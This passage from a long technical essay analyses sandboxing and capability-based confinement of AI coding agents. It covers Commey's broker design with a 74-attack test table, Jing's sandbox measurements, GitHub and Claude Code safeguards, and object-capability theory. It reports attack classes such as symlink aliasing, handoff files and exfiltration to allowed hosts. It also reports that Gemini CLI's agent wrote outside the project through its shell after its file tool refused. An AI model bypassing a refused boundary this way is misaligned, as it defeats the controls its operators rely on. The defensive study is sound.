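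Neither compiler is malicious, but each has access that the person or agent directing it should not have. Hardy's customer used that access to destroy a file, whereas Roy's agent could use it to read one. Hardy's compiler also had two sources of authority, which the operating system could be changed to distinguish. Roy's compiler has only the account it shares with the agent, so it has no separate authority to switch to. Roy found one recent system, ActPlane, that can distinguish programs by which process started them, but under ActPlane the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions and the build fails. Exempting the compiler fixes the build, but the agent can then start the compiler and use its exemption.

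Hardy's distinction separates the compiler route from the recipe route. When the agent asks the compiler for an unusual kind of output, a trusted program carries out a request it should have refused, which is close to the billing accident. When the agent edits the recipe, it supplies the instructions and the build runs them with its own access, as with a Trojan horse. A path limit could stop the agent from editing the recipe, but not from passing it different options. In Roy's setup, only the instruction file addressed either action, and the agent could ignore that file.

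## How much do path limits stop in tests?

Roy's counts came mostly from reasoning about the rules. Two other studies from autumn 2026 ran many attacks against working sandboxes and then checked what had changed on the machine. In both, limits on where a program may write stopped most direct writes to other folders, but did little when the damage happened inside the permitted folder or began with a file saved there.

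### A name and the object behind it

*Names Are Not Objects*, published in October 2026 by Daniel Commey, presents a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells and tests it against simpler designs. Commey argues that many published exploits against coding agents work because a check approves a name, such as a path or the text of a command, and a later step works out which object the name refers to. That object may not be the one the check assumed. For example, a path inside the permitted folder may be a link to a file elsewhere, so a rule that checks only the path's text will allow a write outside the folder.

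Commey finds this gap in five places: paths, commands, repository settings that Git acts on, handoffs, and human approvals. With commands, an option can change what a familiar program does. With approvals, what a request refers to can change after a reviewer approves it and before it runs.

Better checking can in principle close most of these gaps, because the agent touches something the rule was meant to protect. Handoffs, where another program later runs a file the agent wrote, are harder to catch because the agent writes only where the rule allows. To catch one, somebody again has to list the programs that might run the file and how they recognise it.

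### How Zero-Trust Agent Cells work

The design puts the agent in a cell, a process sandbox that covers both the agent's own software and the commands it runs. The agent can't open the project's files, use the network or start a program from there. It has to send signed requests to a broker, a separate program that acts on its behalf.

The broker checks the signature and finds the object that the request refers to. It applies its policy to that object and holds the request if the policy requires a human decision. The reviewer sees the object and not just its name, so if a harmless-looking file is a link to the project's passwords, the reviewer sees a request to read the passwords. An approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and lapses if the object changes. When the broker carries out a file request, it checks that it has reached the file it approved. It also keeps a signed log of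 its decisions and their results.

The default policy has 26 rules about paths. The agent needs approval to read or write files that probably hold credentials, and to write certain files that other tools run or follow, such as editor tasks and agent hooks. The broker refuses direct writes to Git's folder. The policy allows writes to any path that no rule covers.

Programs that the broker starts, such as tests, run in a second sandbox built from the same rules. They have no network access and can't start other programs. They also can't send actions to a reviewer, so this sandbox blocks any action the broker would have held for review.

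### Seventy-four attacks

Commey assumes that the attacker controls the model, the software around it and any code it writes, as if a prompt injection had succeeded completely. The attacker also knows the policy and may have planted files in the project beforehand. Commey treats the operating system, the broker, the policy's author and the reviewer as trusted. The study doesn't cover escapes from the operating system's sandbox, reviewers misled by a persuasive description, or files already in the project that a developer's tools would run anyway.

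The attacks are scripts, so the results don't depend on whether a particular model follows an injected instruction. After each attack, the test software looked for real effects. It searched replies and server logs for unique strings it had planted as fake secrets. It also checked whether files outside the project had changed, whether a commit had appeared in the history, and whether a hostile program had created a file outside the project. If the program ran but couldn't affect anything outside its sandbox, the attack counted as a failure.

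The simplest configuration carried out every request. The second used a tool allowlist, which accepts only listed commands and hosts and rejects paths that visibly point outside the project. A third added a command sandbox modelled on those in deployed agents. Programs in the sandbox could read anything but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they had no network access.

| Attack category | Attacks | Direct access: succeeded | Tool allowlist: succeeded | Allowlist and command sandbox: succeeded | Full system: succeeded | Full system: held for review |
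| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File system | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoffs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Going around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

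The 74 successes with direct access show only that the attacks work when nothing blocks them. The allowlist stopped 8, and adding the command sandbox raised that to 18. In the ten additional attacks, a program started by the agent had to write outside the project or reach something else beyond the sandbox. A write limit enforced by the operating system is meant to stop such attacks.

The 56 attempts that still succeeded make write limits look less effective than they are. Of these, 21 are in the last three categories, where the simpler configurations had no defence. They had no approval step, accepted forged requests and left the agent's own process unconfined. Another 19 are in the first two categories, and 14 of those were attempts to read, which a limit on writing isn't meant to prevent. (Deployed sandboxes can be just as open to reading. Anthropic says that, by default, commands in Claude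 Code's sandbox can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders.) In two of the other five in those two categories, the agent's file tool, which the command sandbox didn't cover, wrote outside the project under a path that looked local.

The full system blocked 58 attacks, held 14 and failed to stop 2. Those two attacks each sent a disguised secret to a service the policy allowed. Commey included them to show where the guarantee ends. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) also conclude from their own tests that approving a destination doesn't approve what is sent there.

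The 14 held attacks were waiting for a person's approval, and they never ran because the reviewer in these trials never answered. A reviewer who approved everything would presumably have let them through. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single defence in the broker's design.

### Eight files that other tools run

All eight handoffs succeeded against the command sandbox. In three of them, the test software ran the tool that reads the file, as a developer would. The other five needed an interactive editor or another agent, so the test software checked only that the harmful content was in the file the tool would read.

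The full system stopped all eight. It held five for review, and its second sandbox blocked the other three, which came from scripts and so couldn't trigger an approval request.

This result applies to Commey's model of a command sandbox, which had no rules about special files inside the project. Codex and Claude Code do protect some of these files. Claude Code's list also includes files that would make Git treat the working folder as an unusual kind of repository, and Anthropic says users can't exempt individual paths from the list. Such lists might well have stopped some of the eight, but Commey didn't run either product.

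The study also replayed the mechanisms of ten incidents that security researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist alone stopped none of them. With the command sandbox added, it stopped four, in which a program started by the agent had to act outside the project. It missed the other six, in which the agent planted a file inside the project or wrote through a link. The full system blocked seven and held three. These ten are better evidence than the rest of the suite that such gaps occur in products people use, because other researchers found them first.

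### What happens to ordinary source code

The eight handoffs used repository metadata, editor tasks, an agent hook and a virtual environment, which is a folder that gives a Python project its own interpreter. None used ordinary source code. The sales company's clean-up function would match none of the 26 rules, so the broker would save it in `reports/` without requesting approval.

Commey acknowledges that if the agent edits a test or a build recipe, the edited version will run when the developer next builds, and "only review of the change can judge it". Anthropic similarly warns users of containers and virtual machines that an agent can still modify a project's code if the project's folder is writable.

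The system's guarantee therefore covers writes to the special files on its list and what the agent and the programs started by the broker do during the session. It doesn't cover ordinary code that somebody runs later. If the test suite had included an attack through an ordinary source file that the developer then ran, the full system would presumably have failed to stop a third attack.

At the sales company, the agent's tests would run without a route to the live database. The broker would hold the agent's commit for approval, which would cover only the exact files the agent had staged. A careful reviewer might spot the mistake then. But a developer who tried the report from the working folder before the commit would get no warning, and if the reviewer approved the commit, the nightly job could still delete the records.

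Even for special files, someone has to keep the list up to date. Commey's rules match the file that makes a folder executable, so renaming the folder doesn't get around them. But if a developer installs a tool that runs some other kind of file, the broker won't protect that file until someone writes a rule for it.

### What the protection costs

To measure how much the system interferes with work, Commey ran 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows on a small Python project, with a simulated reviewer that approved every request. The full system completed 43 operations and 4 workflows and requested approval 8 times. The simpler configurations completed everything without requesting approval.

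The three failed operations were starting another program from a script, creating a virtual environment, and reading protected settings through Python. One of the failed workflows was a build that needed to start other programs. This is a serious limitation because build tools routinely do that. Commey calls the ban on starting other programs "blunt" but kept it because a leftover program could change files while the broker was checking them.

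Speed was less of a problem. A request that did no work took about 4 milliseconds, and Python took 26.4 milliseconds to run instead of 8.0. The prompts could matter more. About one in six operations (eight of 46) led to a prompt, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a turn. That ratio won't hold for every kind of work, and Commey didn't study whether reviewers would tire of the prompts or how accurately they would judge them.

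### A sandbox tested with and without its limits

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to permit it, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. An operating-system sandbox also limits where commands may write.

In Jing's main benchmark, 98.3% of attacks succeeded with direct access, compared with 7.7% under the complete design. Removing the sandbox from that design raised the rate to 30.8%, so much of the protection came from the sandbox. The 7.7% figure relied on a model of the sandbox's behavior, so Jing also ran 94 attack commands against the real sandbox.

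Of these, 28 gave no information about the sandbox. The agent itself refused 5, 10 couldn't run in the test's folder layout, 11 ran without effect, and 2 gave unclear results. Of the remaining 66, the sandbox or its approval step refused 61, and 5 had effects.

In three of the five results, the deleted files were inside the workspace, where the agent had permission to change things. The sandbox had worked as designed, though the owner may not have wanted those files deleted. The fourth result is hard to interpret because the agent had created scratch files. Only the fifth was a real escape, in which a decoy file outside the workspace was deleted with no sign of a refusal.

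That escape exposed the mistaken assumption in Jing's model that a sandbox which blocks writing a file will also block deleting it. The real sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace but allowed deletions in some of those places. Anyone relying on a path limit should test deletion separately.

Jing then turned the sandbox off and ran the payloads again. In 88 usable pairs of runs, 45 payloads that the sandbox had refused now ran, and none that had run before was refused. This is good evidence that such limits stop some payloads, since the payloads and the surrounding software stayed the same. The setting that turned off the sandbox also turned off approval requests, but those accounted for only 4 of the 61 refusals. During the first attempt without the sandbox, two payloads reached the live copy of Jing's system and deleted a protected file. Jing restored it and repeated the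 run without the payloads that could reach that copy.

The measured rate, 5 of 66 or 7.6%, is close to the modelled 7.7% only by coincidence. The model predicted five successes among the 94 payloads, and none of them was among the five that occurred. Jing worked alone on a single Windows machine, so other sandboxes may behave differently.

### Why the counts aren't failure rates

Commey's allowlist and command sandbox failed to stop 56 of 74 attacks (76%), while Jing's sandbox let about 8% of payloads take effect. Both sandboxes limited writes to a workspace. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Jing's payloads were mostly disguised versions of forbidden commands, and a sandbox can refuse many of those commands however they are worded. Commey's suite also included reading secrets, misusing approvals and leaving files for other tools. Adding ten more attacks that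 leave files for other tools would make the command sandbox look worse, even if the sandbox stayed the same.

Designers usually choose their own attacks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and capability models with each other on a shared benchmark. Commey wrote the attacks, the defence and the simplified rivals, and tested one prototype on one Mac. Building the suite and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in Commey's system, seven of them gaps between names and objects. Commey fixed all eight before the final evaluation, so the score of 2 comes from a repaired system tested against attacks that had guided some of the repairs. Extending the suite kept turning up new aliases, and another researcher would probably find more.

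The same caution applies to tests of deployed products. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested write boundaries on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. With permission prompts switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file outside the project through its shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. This shows that the boundary applied to one tool, not the whole process. The runs don't establish how often this would happen in ordinary use. Five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and Li and colleagues say they test "whether a boundary holds, not how often an attack succeeds".

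A real-world rate would also depend on how often agents encounter hostile text, how often they follow it, and whether anyone later runs what they wrote. None of these studies measured all three. Attack suites also leave out honest mistakes. Rashidi cites one measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and notes that none of the access-control papers in the survey dealt with the problem. Even that measurement would probably miss the sales company's accident, because the clean-up function was part of the requested work.

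## Does confining the process that runs the code bound its effects?

A process sandbox limits the running program, so it comes closer to what the sales company needs than a rule about folders does. But it limits only one process and its child processes, and the sales report has three runners. Whether confinement bounds the code's effects depends on which runners it covers and what each has to do.

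### Lampson's rules

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Even if the service can't touch anything else the customer owns, it may do its job badly or leak the data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a bad service short of certifying the program, and the note deals only with leaks. The clean-up function is a service that does its job badly, so the note offers no direct remedy for the company's accident. But its rules help work out which programs a boundary has to enclose.

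Lampson wants to be able to confine any program so that it cannot leak, even if it may stop working as a result. Confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when the program runs. The same file can therefore be confined in one run and unconfined in the next, as when the test command runs the clean-up function under confinement and the nightly job later runs it without.

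The simplest rule is total isolation, under which the confined program keeps no memory between runs and causes no transfer of control to another program. Lampson considers this sufficient but "quite impractical", because it rules out even requests to the operating system. Some of these requests look harmless but leak information. For example, if the system stops two programs from using a file at once, one program can signal to another by opening and closing it.

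Lampson therefore replaces total isolation with transitivity: if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. The operating system itself can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. To deserve that trust, it has to block every route by which data could get out, and Lampson sorts these routes into three kinds:

- A storage channel is anything the system keeps that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, "either shortly after it is written or at some later time".
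- A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which could have some of the data encoded in it.
- A covert channel was never meant to carry information. A program might signal by slowing the machine down, for instance.

Lampson proposes masking for legitimate and covert channels, in which the caller determines what goes into the channel and the system enforces it. For example, the customer would calculate the bill, and the service could refuse the job if it disagreed with the amount.

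A file that a coding agent leaves in a project folder is a storage channel. Lampson was thinking of a service that saves private data where the service's owner can collect it, but the agent's file carries instructions to a runner by the same route. The transitivity rule doesn't cover the nightly job, because the agent never calls it. A timer starts the job long after the agent's process has ended, and the job inherits nothing from the agent's sandbox. The company would have to extend the rule to every program that loads what the agent wrote. It can't just block the channel, because the agent's task was to produce a file for other programs to run.

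### What current sandboxes restrict

In agent sandboxes, every process that a sandboxed command starts inherits the command's limits. Claude Code and Zed both use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and on Linux they use Bubblewrap, which restricts a process's view of the disk and network. Permission rules check a command's text before it runs, while Anthropic explains that the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

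| Default for a sandboxed command | Claude Code, according to Anthropic | Zed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The whole computer except certain denied folders | Most of the disk |
| Writing | Working folder, temporary folder, folders the user added | Open project folders, temporary folder |
| Git's own folder | Hooks and settings are read-only | Everything is read-only |
| Network | No approved hosts at first; new ones need a decision | Blocked until the user approves |
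| Outside the boundary | File and web tools, hooks, local tool servers, language servers | Language servers, extensions, editor tasks, the built-in Git client, the ordinary terminal, other companies' agents |

The limits on reading are the loosest. Anthropic warns that commands can read credential files by default, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Users can block commands from reading specific files and settings. For some credentials, they can also have the sandbox give commands a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox then replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to approved hosts.

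Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user, a classifier model or an existing rule approves the retry, though one mode requires no approval. An administrator can forbid these retries. If the sandbox can't start at all, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, and Zed may do the same on Linux with a warning.

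One such exception could easily come up at the sales company. A sandboxed command in Claude Code reaches other machines only through a proxy. Most database drivers ignore that proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host. This keeps the report's tests away from the live database, but a developer may want to test against real sales. For that, Anthropic's documentation suggests running the script outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. It adds that Claude can edit a script in the working folder, so the developer should review the script whenever the approval prompt appears.

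### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent following a planted instruction could read a private key and send it to a stranger. Without file limits, the agent could escape the sandbox and get network access, for instance by changing a start-up file that the user's terminal runs later.

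The argument is sound, but a key can still get out even when both limits hold. A sandboxed command that can read the key can copy it into a project file, which a program outside the sandbox may later publish, another instance of Lampson's storage channel. The network limit is also fairly coarse because, by default, Claude Code's proxy filters connections by hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that approving a broad site such as GitHub can let data out.

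The 84% drop in permission prompts that Anthropic reports measures interruptions, and the company gives no matching figure for harm prevented.

### How much of the chain to confine

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls sandboxing only individual commands "not sufficient for fully unattended runs", because some tools run outside the sandbox. A user can instead apply the same operating-system limits to the whole agent, or run it in a container, which has its own files and network rules but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives the strongest separation.

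Anthropic also offers sessions in virtual machines that it hosts. In these sessions, the agent's sandbox never contains the user's real GitHub credential. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the credential, checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the credential to the request.

Each option protects the machine where the agent works more than the last, but none of them affects who runs the agent's code afterwards. Of the seven resources counted earlier, the table shows how many the report code can still affect as the company confines more of the chain.

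| What the company confines | What the report code can still affect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's commands | Project folder, temporary folder, home folder, cloud credentials, network, live sales database, outgoing mail | 7 |
| The whole agent, in a virtual machine | The same | 7 |
| Also the developer's runs, with the test command's limits | Project folder, temporary folder, live sales database, outgoing mail | 4 |
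| Also the nightly job, with read-only access to the database and project folder | Project folder, temporary folder, outgoing mail | 3 |

Moving the agent into a virtual machine does not change the total number of resources, although it may be the most expensive step. Confining the developer's runs removes the most resources, but only the last step, which removes one, would have saved the sales records.

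The third row is also optimistic, because it holds only if every developer always starts the report inside the sandbox and no editor service loads the code first. Zed suggests turning off language servers that execute project code and using a terminal prompt that doesn't run programs chosen by the repository. These precautions block only particular routes, and someone has to maintain them on every developer's machine.

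### Build servers

The sales example has no build server, but most software companies have one. It builds and tests proposed changes automatically, so it may run code that nobody has read. GitHub describes such systems as offering "remote code execution as a service".

GitHub's rules for changes from strangers are a good model for changes from agents. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that copying a stranger's change onto the build machine normally runs nothing. The danger comes when the next step builds or tests the change with access to the job's token and secrets. When a change comes from a fork (someone's own copy of the repository), GitHub's ordinary trigger therefore gives the job a read-only token and no other secrets.

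The trigger named in the title instead gives the job the project's secrets and a more powerful token. It is safe by default because the job runs only the project's own code, but developers often override that default to test a fork's change with secrets available. GitHub says this pattern has caused multiple supply-chain compromises, in which attackers reach users through software those users trust. It set 2 December 2026 as the date to start blocking the trigger by default in public repositories that have no policy of their own.

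Build jobs can also affect one another. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that one job can write files to a shared folder that a later job processes, which is a handoff inside the build system. A machine that a company runs itself and reuses can stay compromised after the job that attacked it has finished. GitHub recommends the following:

- Give the job's token read access by default, and add rights only for the jobs that need them.
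- Use build machines that take at most one job, and start each from a clean environment.
- Replace stored cloud keys with short-lived tokens that the cloud provider issues for a particular run.

GitHub applies similar caution to its own coding agent. According to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so builds don't start until a person approves them. GitHub also lets the agent push to only one branch. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement to get test results sooner, but it stays on by default. Approval controls only whether a build runs, so what the code can reach once it is running still depends on the job's own settings.

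These rules work only if GitHub can identify the change as an agent's. If an agent on a developer's machine pushes changes under the developer's account, GitHub will presumably treat them as the developer's own. The company should therefore give the agent a separate account. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly advise developers to build each agent with its own identity and keys.

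Some agents run inside the build system, where by default everything in a job shares the same access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that puts the agent in a container without secrets. The agent can read the repository but can only propose changes to it. After the agent exits, other software filters the proposals. A separate job then carries out the permitted kinds, up to a set limit, such as three proposed code changes per run.

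GitHub says that under this design the agent "does not hold the authority to change" the repository. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has lost the permission but keeps some authority, because another job acts on its proposals. The design limits that authority to certain kinds and numbers of change. GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets could still overwhelm maintainers with pointless requests. It also calls the lack of secrets a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", since coding work needs broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository.

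### The nightly job's account

The nightly job was able to delete the records because its account had permission to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting access to only the resources, operations and periods a task needs, and using credentials that expire when the task is complete. Most of their guidance concerns agents' permissions, but the nightly job is an ordinary program with no model in it. A company could therefore follow the guidance for its agent and never check the nightly job's account.

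A separate service account, one that belongs to a program rather than a person, would have helped most. The report job needs to read the sales tables and send mail. If its account could do only those two things, the database would have rejected the deletion. The job might have stopped with an error and sent no report that night, but the records would have survived. The job can't share this account with other jobs, because the account would then need their permissions too.

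Short-lived credentials would have done less, because the clean-up function ran during the job, while the credential was valid, and deleting the rows may have taken only seconds. They would still be a clear improvement on permanent cloud keys in a developer's home folder, because they limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

A container or virtual machine would have protected the server and any other jobs on it. But the job would still have needed a route to the sales database and a password for it, and with the old account's password the deletion would still have succeeded. The setting that mattered here was in the database, though many people think of isolation as a property of the machine.

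### Harm within the rights a job needs

Confining every runner and giving each one only the rights it needs would prevent the accident described, and the company can easily set up a read-only account. In general, though, a useful job needs some real rights, and the sandbox can't detect whether the code is misusing them.

The report code can do harm just by reading data and sending mail. It could send the managers a wrong total, or send customers' details to the wrong address. Outgoing mail is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. The company could mask it by having a separate program send the mail, with a fixed list of recipients and a fixed layout that has room only for monthly totals. This would stop the customers' details from going to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop a wrong total, which would fit the layout.

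Suppose the company does want the nightly job to remove rows left by trial runs. If those rows are in a separate table, the account can be allowed to delete only from that table, and the same bug could destroy only trial data. If they are mixed in with real sales, the database needs a reliable mark that distinguishes them and that the report code can't change. Without such a mark, an account that can delete trial rows can also delete sales records, and only the agent's code, which contained the bug, protects those records.

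The Australian Signals Directorate gives a comparable scenario. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A sandbox with the same permissions would also have allowed the deletion. The guidance recommends narrower permissions, and human approval before an agent deletes critical records. Similarly, Zed says that if a user grants an agent write access to the home folder, its sandbox won't and shouldn't stop the agent from adding a malicious login key there, because the user granted that access.

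Some newer designs deliberately give isolated code access to real systems. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which the agent writes a single program that calls its tools as functions, instead of requesting them one at a time. The program runs in isolation from the model, but a function it calls may reach a real database or file system. They found that this saved time and model usage but greatly enlarged the attack surface, with sixteen classes of attack. They propose combining containers with checks on the code, since a container alone leaves the tools available.

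A process is also a large unit to give rights to. Everything in the nightly job runs under one account, so a function that only formats a table has the same access to the sales figures and the mail system as the rest of the program. The company could split the job so that a small program written by a developer queries the database and saves the monthly totals, while the agent's formatting code runs in a second process that can read only those totals. This is practical for two parts connected by a simple file, but a larger program may contain hundreds of functions and libraries that call one another constantly. Giving each its own process and account would make the program slow and hard to maintain.

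## Do capabilities bound what the code can do?

The object-capability model can limit separate parts of a program without giving each its own process, by setting boundaries between functions and objects. Code can act only through the references it holds, so a developer could pass the agent's report function two fairly harmless references, and it could reach nothing else.

### Two ways to copy a file

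Miller and Shapiro explain the idea with two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. One is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes `cp` the two file names as text, and `cp` has to look them up among all the user's files. The user might name any file, so the least authority `cp` needs to do its job is the right to read and write every file that the user can.

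In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell looks up the names, opens both files and passes `cat` the open handles. On today's systems `cat` also runs with all of the user's rights, but the copy would still work if the operating system left it only the two handles. Miller and Shapiro observe that ordinary systems already support both styles, and that object-capability systems differ mainly by removing the `cp` style.

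The nightly job runs the report code in the `cp` style. The code contains the name of the database and runs with the job account's permission to change it.

### How code gets a reference

In the object-capability model, a program is made up of objects. Each object has some code and a private set of references to other objects, and these references are its capabilities. An object can affect anything outside itself only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and the message may carry other references.

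An object can get a reference from its creator at the start, from a message, or by creating the thing that the reference points to. A loader turns code into a running object. It takes the code and a list of references, and the new object starts with only those references. The code itself is only data, so a stranger's code brings no access of its own.

Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she has a reference to Carol and a reference to Bob through which to send it. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, no object can introduce one group to the other, whatever code they contain. An analyst can therefore bound what a piece of code might do without reading it, by starting from the references it receives and following the graph. An analyst could follow chains of permissions under ordinary accounts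 too, but would have to start from everything the account can name instead of a short list that the caller chose.

Capabilities bound what code can do only if the language stops code from turning a number into a reference, reading another object's private state, or sharing mutable global variables with the rest of the program. C++ doesn't meet this condition because it lets programs turn numbers into references. Java and Smalltalk don't either, because two objects can interact through global variables without holding references to each other.

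The capability model doesn't restrict data. Miller and Shapiro say that if Alice can work out somebody's private key, she can have it. The same is true of a database password that the agent finds in a settings file. The password is useless without a reference to the network, but code that has one can log in with the password.

### The sales report with two references

Suppose a developer at the sales company writes the nightly job's main program in a language that meets these conditions. The main program connects to the live database and opens an output file. It also creates a query object whose only operation returns the sales for a given month. Then it loads the agent's report function and gives it references to the query object and the output file. When the function finishes, the main program mails the file to a fixed list of managers.

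The agent's clean-up function can no longer delete anything, because the query object has no delete operation and the function can't open its own connection without a reference to the network. Depending on the language, either the compiler rejects the code, or the call fails during the night and the managers get no report. The sales records survive in both cases, even if the job still uses the powerful account that allowed the accident.

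The report code could originally affect seven resources, but now it can affect only one file and the text of one email. The report function has permission to write the file. It has authority over the email because the main program sends whatever the file contains. The read-only database account would also have protected the records, but the code could still have emailed customers' details to a stranger.

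Someone has to check the query object carefully. If it accepted any database command as text, the report code could send a deletion through it, and the connection behind it would have the rights to carry that out. But the object is only a few lines long, and it doesn't change when the agent rewrites the report.

The bound also holds only when this main program loads the function, not when a developer imports the same file into an ordinary script.

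### Three old objections

In a 2003 paper, Miller and colleagues disputed three common beliefs about capabilities: that they are equivalent to access control lists, that they can't confine a program, and that they can't be revoked.

The belief that access lists and capabilities are equivalent comes from picturing rights as a table like the one Harrison and colleagues used. An access list stores a resource's column and a capability list stores a program's row, so they seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table is a snapshot that doesn't show how rights may change or how a program refers to a resource. Under access lists, a program must name a resource separately from the right to use it, and this separation allowed Hardy's compiler to be misused. An access list also has to name the programs it covers. That is manageable for a few hundred user accounts but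 impractical for objects that a running program constantly creates and discards, so in practice the report function could not have its own entry.

In an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to objects it has a reference to, which answers the objection that capabilities can't confine a program because it can pass them to anyone. A more careful version of the objection goes back to Boebert's 1984 argument. It concerns a system with a secret level and a public level, where secret programs may read public memory but must not write to it. A public program stores its own capability to write public memory in that memory. A secret program reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets to public memory. The attack works if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Miller and colleagues answer that nearly all capability systems treat the two separately, so a secret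 program can have permission to read data from public memory but not capabilities.

Miller and Shapiro compare confinement to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The calculator might give wrong answers, but it can't report the owner's finances to the manufacturer, because the owner can see that no wires come out of the box. In software, the customer accepts only the code and supplies all its initial references. The customer has no such assurance about a service already running elsewhere, because they can't tell what references it has.

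The objection about revocation is partly correct. Once Bob holds a reference, nobody can take it away. But Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarder that passes messages on to Carol, rather than a direct reference to Carol, and keep a switch that turns the forwarder off. Turning it off makes the reference useless to Bob and to anyone he shared it with. David Redell described this in 1974. The sales company's main program could use it to disable the query object as soon as the report is finished.

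Miller and colleagues trace the last two beliefs to the picture of a capability as a physical key, which its holder can copy for anybody. Both beliefs would be true if capabilities worked that way. One drawback of forwarders, however, is that they can hide who has access to an object. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Bob wouldn't appear on the list, because his only reference is to the forwarder.

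In a 2015 mailing-list message, Peter Gutmann compared the paper by Miller and colleagues to an imaginary "Monorail Myths Demolished", arguing that one can demolish all sorts of myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that needn't work in practice. This is a reasonable complaint about how few people used capability systems, but it doesn't refute the replies, which concern what such systems can do in principle.

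### Capabilities in an ordinary operating system

*Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes an attempt to make capabilities practical by adding them to FreeBSD, an existing Unix operating system. FreeBSD has included Capsicum since version 9. A process opens the files and connections it needs and then enters "capability mode". From then on, the kernel denies it access to system-wide names, so it can't open a file by its path, signal another process by its number or connect to a network address of its choice. Its child processes inherit the mode, and no process can leave it.

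The process keeps its open handles, which work much like object references. A process with an ordinary read-only Unix handle can still change the file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore gives each handle a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60, and a process can only narrow that list. A process with a handle to a folder can open files below it. The kernel refuses any path that includes a step up to the parent folder, even if the path would end up back inside. Watson and colleagues chose this rule because two cooperating processes could otherwise rearrange the folders during the check and escape.

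Watson and colleagues needed only about ten lines of code to sandbox tcpdump, a network monitoring tool with a history of security flaws, with Capsicum, and about 100 for the Chromium browser. One of Chromium's sandboxes for another operating system took 22,000 lines. Capsicum added 2.4 milliseconds to a run of the compression tool gzip, regardless of the file's size.

The approach works best for a program whose needs the developer can predict. For other programs, *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* (Freeland, 2025) describes helper processes. The program opens a channel to a helper before entering capability mode and can later use it, for example, to look up an internet address. Freeland describes this as poking holes in the sandbox's walls. The program can use everything the helper offers unless the developer restricts the channel, perhaps to looking up a single named host.

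### A theorem about unknown code

Like chains of permissions, the reference graph often shows only that an action might be possible. In the reworked sales example, the query object holds the database connection, so ruling out a deletion requires showing that the query object never passes a delete request to the database.

*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, by Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, gives a way to prove such results. In one example, a function converts text to upper case and sends it to a printer. If unknown code can reach the printer only through this function, everything it prints should be in upper case. We can't prove this from the graph, because the function holds a reference to the printer and the printer can print anything.

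They call the general principle effect parametricity. If every value that a piece of code can access produces only acceptable effects, then the code as a whole produces only acceptable effects. For their simplest language, the theorem is

$$\Gamma \vdash e \;\text{ and }\; \gamma \in [\![\Gamma]\!]_{\mu,\rho} \;\Longrightarrow\; \gamma(e) \in \mathcal{E}[\mu\,\mathrm{Val}_{\mu,\rho}]$$

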